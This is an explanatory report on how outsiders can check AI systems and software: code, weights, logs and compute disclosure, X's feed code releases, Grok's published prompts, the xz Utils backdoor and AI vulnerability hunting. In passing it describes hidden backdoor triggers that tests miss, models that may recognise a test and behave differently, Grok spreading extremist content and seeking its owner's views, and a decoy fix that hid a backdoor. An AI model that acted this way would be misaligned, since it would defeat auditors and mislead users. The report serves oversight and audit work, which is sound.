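# Open code, published resource allocations and human audit as checks on powerful AI systems

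## What outsiders need in order to check an AI system

Outside oversight of AI depends on information that the developer holds. A company that develops a large AI model knows what data it was trained on, what instructions it runs under, what it has done recently, and how much the company is spending to make the next model safe. Customers, journalists and regulators mostly see only the model's answers. Transparency means giving outsiders some of the rest. In an audit, someone other than the developer tests claims or conduct against evidence and reports a conclusion.

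A developer can narrow the gap in three main ways. It can publish its code, so that anyone can read how the system works. It can publish its resource allocation, meaning how it divides computing power, staff and money among purposes such as training new models, serving customers and safety research. Or it can let people audit the system, during operation or afterwards. How much outsiders can learn from each of these depends on which part of the system it opens up.

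### The parts of a system

In an ordinary computer program, the code determines what the program does. If a programmer writes a rule that a late tax return carries a fixed penalty, anyone who knows the programming language can find that rule in the code. Most AI now works differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) explains the difference with a spam filter. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer works out which features of a message go with which label, so nobody has to write the rule. The code contains the procedure for finding a pattern, and the pattern is stored in the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the trained model does. A large language model has billions of weights.

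So reading a trained model's code reveals little about how the model will behave. The same spam filter code will block different messages if it is trained on another company's e-mail. Readers can learn from the code what input the system takes, whether a filter screens the output, and what the training procedure rewards, but not whether the model flatters its users or gives worse answers to people with foreign names. The social network X left readers in roughly this position when it published the code for its feed without the numbers that determine what the feed shows.

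A model's weights determine its behavior, but they are a very long list of numbers, and no one can tell from reading them what the model will do. To learn from them, a researcher has to run the model, examine its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), or train it a little further and observe the result.

Training data help explain where a behavior came from. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who made the earlier selections had done so. Someone with access to the old files could have traced the discrimination to its source. Outsiders can use training data to decide what to test for, but they cannot determine from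 the data alone what a particular model learned.

Outsiders also need to see the instructions a model receives at run time. A company that offers a chatbot usually adds its own text before the user's message, telling the model, for example, to be polite, to avoid discussing competitors, or to follow certain rules when someone asks about medication. It may also attach documents or let the model use tools. Two services with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently. An operator can also rewrite the instructions in an afternoon without retraining the model, so an audit from a few months ago may not apply to the current service.

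Logs record the requests a system received, the answers it gave, and the actions of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. They are the most direct evidence of past conduct, but there are far too many for people to read in full. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the AI company Anthropic, says the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions for August 2026. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. An outsider with the complete logs would have the same volume to review, probably with fewer staff.

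Compute, the computing power used to train, run or experiment with models, is evidence about the developer more than about the model. It can help outsiders judge whether a company that promises safety research is paying for it, and how hard the company is pushing toward a more capable successor. Outsiders usually have to estimate compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates it for five leading developers. Even a perfect count of a company's own chips would not be enough, because some developers mainly rent theirs from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

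### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and usually permits fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Definitions vary, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data. An auditor who reports "white-box access" should therefore list what that access included.

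One reason not to rely on black-box tests is that they can reveal faults but can't prove there are none without further assumptions about the system. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on how well the auditor guesses which ones matter. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off, so tests that leave out the trigger will miss it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

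White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. Attack algorithms can use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, to find inputs that make the model fail. A black-box tester has to try inputs more or less blindly. Some of the attacks found with gradients are strings of gibberish that no person would have thought to type. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back harmful abilities that earlier training had only suppressed.

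There is also the prospect of evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues take sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user, as their example. A black-box tester can compare the answers that a model gives to self-declared conservatives and liberals, and pile up cases. A white-box auditor can ask whether the user's politics are detectable anywhere in the model's internal activity. If a classifier trained on that activity cannot tell the two groups apart, the model has little to pander with. (A failed classifier may, of course, just be a poor classifier, and the paper concedes that these methods are imperfect.)

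*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by contrast, argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit. The paper calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognize a test and behave differently in it. Still, the paper is right that documents about a system are no substitute for testing it. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since this one treats black-box access as a minimum and the other argues that the minimum is not enough.

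Developers reasonably worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards, most of which already exist in other fields. An auditor could run tools on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, although nobody had yet designed one that was both flexible and secure enough when the paper was written. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts could bind AI auditors to confidentiality, as they do financial auditors.

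To check a resource allocation, outsiders need a different kind of access, to the company's records of how it uses its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person or account responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. The company publishes the share of computing in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from the work it has labeled as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor verifies all of this. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that further auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

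### Three early arguments about openness

In *Open Source AI*, an essay from the late 2000s, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for opening up AI designs as a protection against corruption. Anyone who acts for others, as a politician does for voters or an executive for shareholders, may serve private interests instead, and the standard protection is to make that person's decisions and circumstances known. Hibbard reasoned that the people who design superhuman AI, and those who control the resources for it, act for all of humanity whether or not they want to, so humanity should be able to see the design.

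Hibbard also argued that open designs would help people catch errors. He doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it evolved. Without a proof, he thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws, and even a proof would need outside readers to catch its mistakes. He recognized that open designs would also help malicious and incompetent builders. He answered that benign and competent builders must outcompete them, and he expected progress to be gradual enough for democratic governments to respond. The weaker part of his argument, in hindsight, is its reliance on people reading a design. The code of a modern model is mostly a design for training, and much of what those readers would want to check is in the weights.

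In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a laboratory can be open to different degrees about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that the consequences differ for each. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good as long as it did not lead to openness about the rest. Sharing code and science could be dangerous late in development, because competitors with the same algorithms run a closer race. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after everything else works, a team in a close race that stops to build it may lose the lead to a team that does not.

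Bostrom argued that developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety is likely to survive longer inside a project, and outsiders may correct it. He favored partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise the organization's plans and goals. This is closer to an audit than to publication, and much less open than Total Research Transparency, a later proposal to make nearly all AI research public.

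In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of the transparency ideal. Some concern power, since exposure works by shame and an industry that feels none can carry on. Others concern volume, as when an organization answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper. Their more basic objection is that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions around the software and keeps changing, so inspecting the software at one moment misses much of what makes the system act as it does. They grant that inspection can provide insight and prompt further inquiry, but deny that it produces accountability by itself. Anyone who offers a disclosure as a safeguard therefore has to show how it would lead to accountability.

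### Four questions to put to every case

Outsiders need to know whether a disclosure is complete, because an accurate figure can leave out most of what matters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a breakdown of the company's compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the 6% estimate, which covers only the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic cautioned, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the total effort. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, is also incomplete. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that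 laboratories rarely share such data. He also noted that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

Outsiders need a way to check that a disclosure matches what the developer runs and spends. The code on a public website may differ from the code on the company's servers, and customers may get a different model from the one an auditor tested. Spending figures depend heavily on how work is classified. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary between work that improves capabilities and work that does not is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. They would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, and they want a definition that holds up when companies reframe what they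 do. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassified work and compute outside the company's own accounts can distort a disclosure even when nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic says that it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations to monitor its published measures from inside the company.

Outsiders need the skill and time to interpret what an organization discloses. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) takes up transparency scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An organization can open all its documents and remain opaque because nobody outside is equipped to process them. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article, argues that no one can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Access alone does not create that audience, because people need a reason to spend weeks on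 the material and usually need to be paid for it.

Outsiders need a way to get faults acted on once they find them. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a disclosure is meaningful only if the people it concerns can act on it, for instance by contesting a decision. An auditor's finding likewise has to reach someone who can act on it, whether a regulator with the power to order a change, a customer who can leave, a court, or at least a developer that has publicly committed to respond. Ananny and Crawford note that if a corrupt practice continues after it is exposed, the public may learn mainly that exposure does not matter, and grow more cynical.

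## X's published feed code: readable code without the numbers that decide

X, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 when it was called Twitter, is the only large social network that has published code for ranking its users' feeds. Before the purchase, conservatives complained that Twitter restricted their reach, and critics have since accused Musk of increasing his own. Published code ought to help settle such disputes, because anyone could find a rule that a programmer had written to favor someone.

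### The 2023 release

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analyzed it in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and found a standard system for predicting engagement, meaning likes, replies, retweets and other reactions. Twitter had left out the models that make the predictions and the data that trained them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy, so nobody could run the code to find out why a certain tweet had reached a certain person. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training its classifiers, the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, for fear that people would use it to evade them. Narayanan considered this a significant gap because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

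In his view, the most important disclosure was a short table of coefficients that set how much each kind of engagement counted. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. Twitter had to publish this table separately because it adjusted the numbers often and stored them outside the code. Readers could not have learned these weights from the code alone.

Other readers were more critical. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that any release of the algorithm without the data was "completely dishonest." That seems too harsh, because no major platform had published its engagement formula before. But the formula was useful only while it was current. Narayanan noted one early change to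 the file, but the regular updates Musk had promised never came after that, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

### What X published in January 2026

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days, including all the code that determines which ordinary posts and advertisements users see. He said X would publish it again every four weeks, with notes for developers on what had changed. PPC Land (2026) reported that the code appeared on January 20 under a license that lets anyone use and modify it.

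According to X's documentation (2026), when a user opens the "For You" feed, the app's default view, the system first looks up whom the user follows and what the user has recently liked, replied to or shared. It then collects candidate posts through two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. One neural network in Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and Phoenix picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

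Phoenix scores the remaining posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI. For each post, the transformer predicts the probability of 15 actions that the user might take, among them liking the post, replying to it, pausing on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a coefficient and adds up the results:

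score = Σ (coefficient × probability of the action)

Actions that suggest interest have positive coefficients, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. (X calls the coefficients weights, but they are settings in a formula, separate from the transformer's learned weights.) The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam, violent material and deleted posts.

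A reader can learn from this, for example, that the transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates in its batch. But in January a reader could not learn which posts would rank highest, and a small example shows why.

Suppose the feed has room for one more post. The transformer gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Ignore the other actions, and call the coefficient for a like L and the one for a reply R. Then:

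score of A = 0.10 L + 0.01 R

score of B = 0.04 L + 0.03 R

A ranks higher when a reply counts for less than three times as much as a like. If both have a coefficient of 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. With Twitter's coefficients from 2023, B wins by 0.425 to 0.185. The January release contained the formula but no coefficients, so even a reader who knew all four probabilities could not have told which post X would rank higher.

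No outsider knew the probabilities either, since X had not released the trained transformer or its training data. PPC Land found nothing on how X ranks advertisements, although Musk had promised to publish this. The release also had no tests, example data or record of earlier versions. The documentation called the published transformer "representative of the model used internally" apart from some optimizations for scale, so the published code differed slightly from what X was running.

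### The criticism and X's defense

Researchers who might have used the release for an audit said they couldn't. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release gave only a pretense of transparency. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce X's feed because he had the code for running the model but not the model itself. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon most wanted the training data, to look for bias.

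Many X users drew conclusions from the code anyway. One post, with more than 350,000 views, told people that X would now reward those who "conversate." Thickstun said nobody could infer such things from what X had published.

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued that the new system was less transparent than the old one. X had boasted of removing every hand-written feature, but a bias that programmers once had to write into the code can now be learned by the model, where people reading the code can't see it. On this view, Musk needs no rule favoring right-wing populists if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Wiedemann overstates how much the older code revealed. It did label posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans, but Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and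 they soon deleted them. His general point still holds. The labels caused an argument in 2023 because people could find them, and searching the code for a name won't reveal a learned preference.

X said it left out the coefficients "for security reasons," presumably because spammers could tune their posts to them. Musk admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" but argued that people could at least watch the company improve it, which no other social network allowed. The security argument has some merit, but Narayanan had already answered a version of it in 2023, arguing that platforms can detect attempts to game a formula and can make the formula harder to game. X also weakened the argument by publishing the coefficients seven months later.

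### The updates, and the coefficients at last

X did not publish the promised four-weekly updates. BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* reported that after four months the repository still held only the January version. Musk responded to critics by promising monthly updates again. On May 15 X published a new version, which included code for placing advertisements in the feed and a small trained model that X called a "mini" Phoenix. Outsiders could now run the process from start to finish, but the small model produced the rankings, and X still gave no coefficients.

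In July Musk went further and promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" once the company had checked it for security holes. He also said that X would invite outside reviewers to confirm that it was running the published code (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*).

The August 13 release was 10 to 15 times the size of the earlier codebase, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and it included the coefficients. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian news report, lists a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5, and copying a post's link to share it elsewhere at 20. With these weights, post B scores 0.17 and post A scores 0.10. If B comes from an account that the user doesn't follow, the system multiplies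 its score by 0.75, which gives about 0.13 and still ranks B above A.

The negative coefficients are far larger. A report has a coefficient of −234, and users who did not know what it multiplied immediately concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. X explained the next day that the system multiplies the coefficient by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. For a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. Without the large coefficient, such a rare event would hardly affect the score.

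Readers also learned how X limits posts without removing them, information that Narayanan had complained was missing in 2023. Posts with certain labels, for spam or some kinds of sexual content, stay visible to the author's followers, but the system stops recommending them to strangers. One label, named `FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY`, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The code also boosts little-known authors, with a limit of 1,000 followers, by lifting some of their new posts to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. Reading code is a good way to find rules like these, which someone wrote by hand.

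Along with the code, X began testing a page called "Under the Hood," where a random group of users could download a summary of the labels that had limited their account or posts over the past month. In September the company added cases in which a local law had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The summary is probably more useful than the code to someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts, because it concerns their own account, but they still have to trust X that it is complete.

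Updates became more frequent after August. The best record of them comes from Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the details need some caution. According to his *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by December the coefficient for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the one for a like stood at 0.708. Only the ratio between coefficients affects the order of posts, so the penalty had weakened despite its larger coefficient, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. Mick also found new code that cancels the credit for predicted replies when a post solicits them. The public code lacked one switch for this feature, so he could only guess that X had turned it on.

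*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August code, lists the live model's trained weights, the advertising auction and several filtering thresholds as still missing. A reader who is given the four probabilities can now calculate that B beats A, but only X knows the probabilities for a real user and a real post.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether X's servers run the published code. Apple has tried to solve this problem for its own AI servers with hardware that proves which software it has loaded. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, X let some researchers see the code before the August release but did not name them. Reading the code early would not show them what the servers run, which Musk's outside reviewers were supposed to confirm.

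### Measuring what the feed does

Wiedemann's suspicion is about the feed's effects, which researchers can study without any code. They can change what people see, or compare people who have the algorithm with people who don't, and measure the difference.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues ran an experiment on X in 2023. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. After seven weeks, users who had moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one held more conservative views on several questions, including which policies mattered most, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other party had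 not measurably changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers could partly explain why, because they had also examined people's feeds and the accounts they followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organizations. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Researchers who had only tested switching the algorithm off might have concluded that it had no political effect.

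The formula that Twitter published a few months before this experiment has coefficients for likes, retweets and replies, but contains nothing about politics. It gave readers no reason to expect a conservative or liberal tilt, because the tilt depends on what the models learned and on what people on the platform post and react to. The experiment shows that the feed shifted opinions, but not which part of the system was responsible or whether anyone intended it. It was also out of date by the time it was published, because X had already replaced the 2023 system with the one based on Grok.

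*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers changed the ranking themselves, through a browser extension that 1,256 participants used on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. As the feed loaded, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others. After ten days, participants' feelings toward the other party had shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, warming among those who saw less of this material and cooling among those who saw more. There was no detectable difference between the parties.

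The method's main attraction is that it did not require X's cooperation. The result shows that the order of posts affects how hostile people are, so a coefficient or learned preference that favors angry posts would do some harm. It does not show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile, because the researchers tested a ranking they had designed.

Studies like these are expensive, and they depend on volunteers who let researchers into their feeds. Collecting public posts in bulk and seeing which ones spread would be cheaper. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and all but ended outside research through its data interface at about the time it was publishing its code. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data, and on December 5, 2025, the European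 Commission decided that X had broken this requirement. It found that X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for instance by scraping (automatically copying web pages), and that X's procedure for granting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

The decision also covered two other violations, a misleading design for the blue checkmark and a deficient public archive of advertisements, and the fine for all three was 120 million euros. A month later, the Commission extended until the end of 2026 an order that requires X to keep its records on algorithms and illegal content, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. Musk made his January promise in the same week. The code X then published could not replace the data. Researchers who want to know whether the feed spreads a certain kind of post need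 to see posts and how far they traveled, which even the whole codebase would not show.

### Grok's published prompts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a simpler case than X's feed code because its published instructions are short and in plain English. It answers users who mention it in posts on X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt, its run-time instructions, without authorization and against company policy. The company promised a review process that employees could not bypass and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

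People could now read what xAI said it was telling the model and see when the text changed. This proved useful within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in early July. Readers of the published prompt found a recent line telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and they saw xAI delete it. That line was a plausible cause. A few days later, xAI said that a change in code upstream of the bot had exposed Grok to instructions that made it imitate the extremist tone of users' posts. Outsiders couldn't check this explanation because they had no access to that code.

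The same month, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt that Grok repeated to him. xAI later explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it was xAI's product and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt to stop this. Willison caught the behavior because Grok displayed its searches, and he would not have predicted it from the prompt.

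Outsiders could partly test whether a published prompt was genuine by asking Grok to recite its instructions and comparing the two texts. A match is decent evidence, though a model can recite inaccurately and a company can add text for some users or topics. Outsiders could not confirm who had made the unauthorized change in May, or whether the new review process would stop the next one. An employee who could change the live prompt without permission could presumably also have left the public copy unchanged.

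## The xz Utils backdoor: public code that few people read

The people who read X's feed code never had the live model, so they could not have caught many of its possible problems. Open-source software is a fairer test of whether people inspect public code, because outsiders can read all of it and its full change history. Programmers have long argued that this openness makes software safer. Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and Hibbard's case for open AI designs relied on much the same idea.

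In March 2024 a developer found a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A backdoor in ordinary software is a hidden way into the computers that run it. This one had been in public files for five weeks, and whoever put it there had spent more than two years preparing.

### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. For years he was the project's only maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the program, and he worked on it in his own time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

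*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the takeover from public e-mails and change records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. The following spring, complaints under two other names appeared on the project's mailing list, saying that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Many of the e-mail addresses involved turn up nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project." By the end of June 2022 he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already."

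By December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first release. That month Jia Tan also changed the settings of Google's automated testing service for open-source projects so that its bug reports about xz went to Jia Tan. Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024.

### Half a second

The target was SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to distant computers. SSH does not need xz, but several Linux distributions (projects that assemble Linux and other software into a complete system) use a modified version that loads part of xz. On those systems the attacker could have run any command without logging in.

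Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) stresses that he is not a security researcher. Over a few weeks he had noticed that SSH logins on his test systems used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool kept reporting errors. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, and then found that the fault came from xz itself. He warned Debian and other distributors privately on March 28 and published his report the next day.

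Testers at Red Hat, a Linux company, had been getting the same memory errors that he had noticed since March 4. Jia Tan published a decoy fix, then quietly changed the backdoor so that the errors stopped, and according to Cox the decoy worked.

When Freund raised the alarm, the backdoor had reached Debian's development versions, a Fedora beta and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that takes in new software continuously. It had not reached the stable versions that most servers run. Jia Tan had been pressing Fedora to include it since February, and on the day of Freund's warning asked Ubuntu to include it too, with Ubuntu's next long-term version due in April. The attack might not have lasted long, because developers of another Linux component had just approved a change that would have cut the link between SSH and xz. But that change had not yet reached users, and LWN thought the backdoor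 could have ended up on vast numbers of systems.

### One reviewer with too little time

Companies all over the world ran xz, but running a program gives nobody a reason to read its code. In practice the main reviewer was Collin, who had brought in Jia Tan because he was short of time and so had little time to check Jia Tan's work line by line. A change from February 2024 contained a small typo that permanently disabled a security feature. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably just missed the typo.

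Even a more careful reader might have missed the backdoor. Jia Tan hid most of it in files that looked like damaged or unusual compressed data for testing the program. Compression tools commonly come with such files, and according to a note written long before Jia Tan joined, many of them had no better "source code" than the files themselves.

### The package was not the public source

Many distributions build xz from a release package that a maintainer prepares, not from the public code repository. Jia Tan's packages contained a modified build script, and the hidden files did nothing without it. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both affected packages and that this script was never in the repository. Someone who had read the entire repository would therefore have found some odd test files but no working backdoor.

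More readers would not have solved this problem, because they would have been reading the repository and not the package. Comparing the two would have helped, although packages normally contain some extra files, so one more would not have looked suspicious. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day of Freund's private warning. Another remedy is a reproducible release, which anyone can rebuild from the public source to check that the result is identical. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists reproducible releases among the defenses of curl, the data-transfer tool he maintains, along with a ban on binary files that nobody can read.

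### What openness did after the alarm

Defenders of open source can fairly reply that the attack failed because the code was open. Freund traced the slow SSH logins to xz, found the hidden files, and listed the changes that had introduced them and the account responsible. His report already included injected code that another developer had isolated and a third developer's script for detecting affected machines. Debian went back to an older version of xz within a day. Collin then reviewed the project's changes one by one, posting notes on his Tukaani website, and released a clean version at the end of May. If xz had been a closed product, Freund would probably have had to report the slow logins to the vendor and wait for a response.

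I would not stretch this into a defense of Raymond's claim.

Freund noticed the backdoor by running the software, and he read the code only after he had something to look for. The project's openness also let an anonymous stranger take it over.

### AI as a new supply of readers

AI might read the public code that few people have time to read. In April 2026, through a program named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit).

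*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for bugs. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with those most likely to have bugs. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs, and wrote a report if it found any. A final copy assessed whether each reported bug was real and important.

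The oldest flaw they reported was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could use it to crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

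Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and used the value 65,535 to mean "no section here." Ordinary video never has that many sections, but an attacker could build a frame that did, and the program would then treat an empty position as a real one and crash. Developers had tested FFmpeg on millions of random files, but neither those tests nor any human reader had caught the flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important flaws. Both cases are evidence against Raymond's claim as a description of the past, because the code was well known and people had examined it for decades.

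These findings are less informative about backdoors. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an existing tool can confirm them automatically. Sabotaged code may run exactly as its author intended, with no crash to reveal the problem. A later search came somewhat closer to the xz case. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that the 493 issues, found across 25 projects, included silently disabled protections. The typo in xz also silently disabled a protection.

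### Too many reports for the people who fix them

Finding flaws is now much faster than confirming and repairing them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and counted 629 as patched, about one in eight. In May, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been patched, about one in sixteen. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled.

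The security company VulnCheck gives a bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which says that only 217 findings have been fixed. That number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which evidently lags behind its dashboard. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, although maintainers had never received most of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. He adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without telling anyone.

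Outsiders have also had trouble checking the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial answer, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of their unreleased reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, so once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that it is the one the company had in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether the flaw is real.

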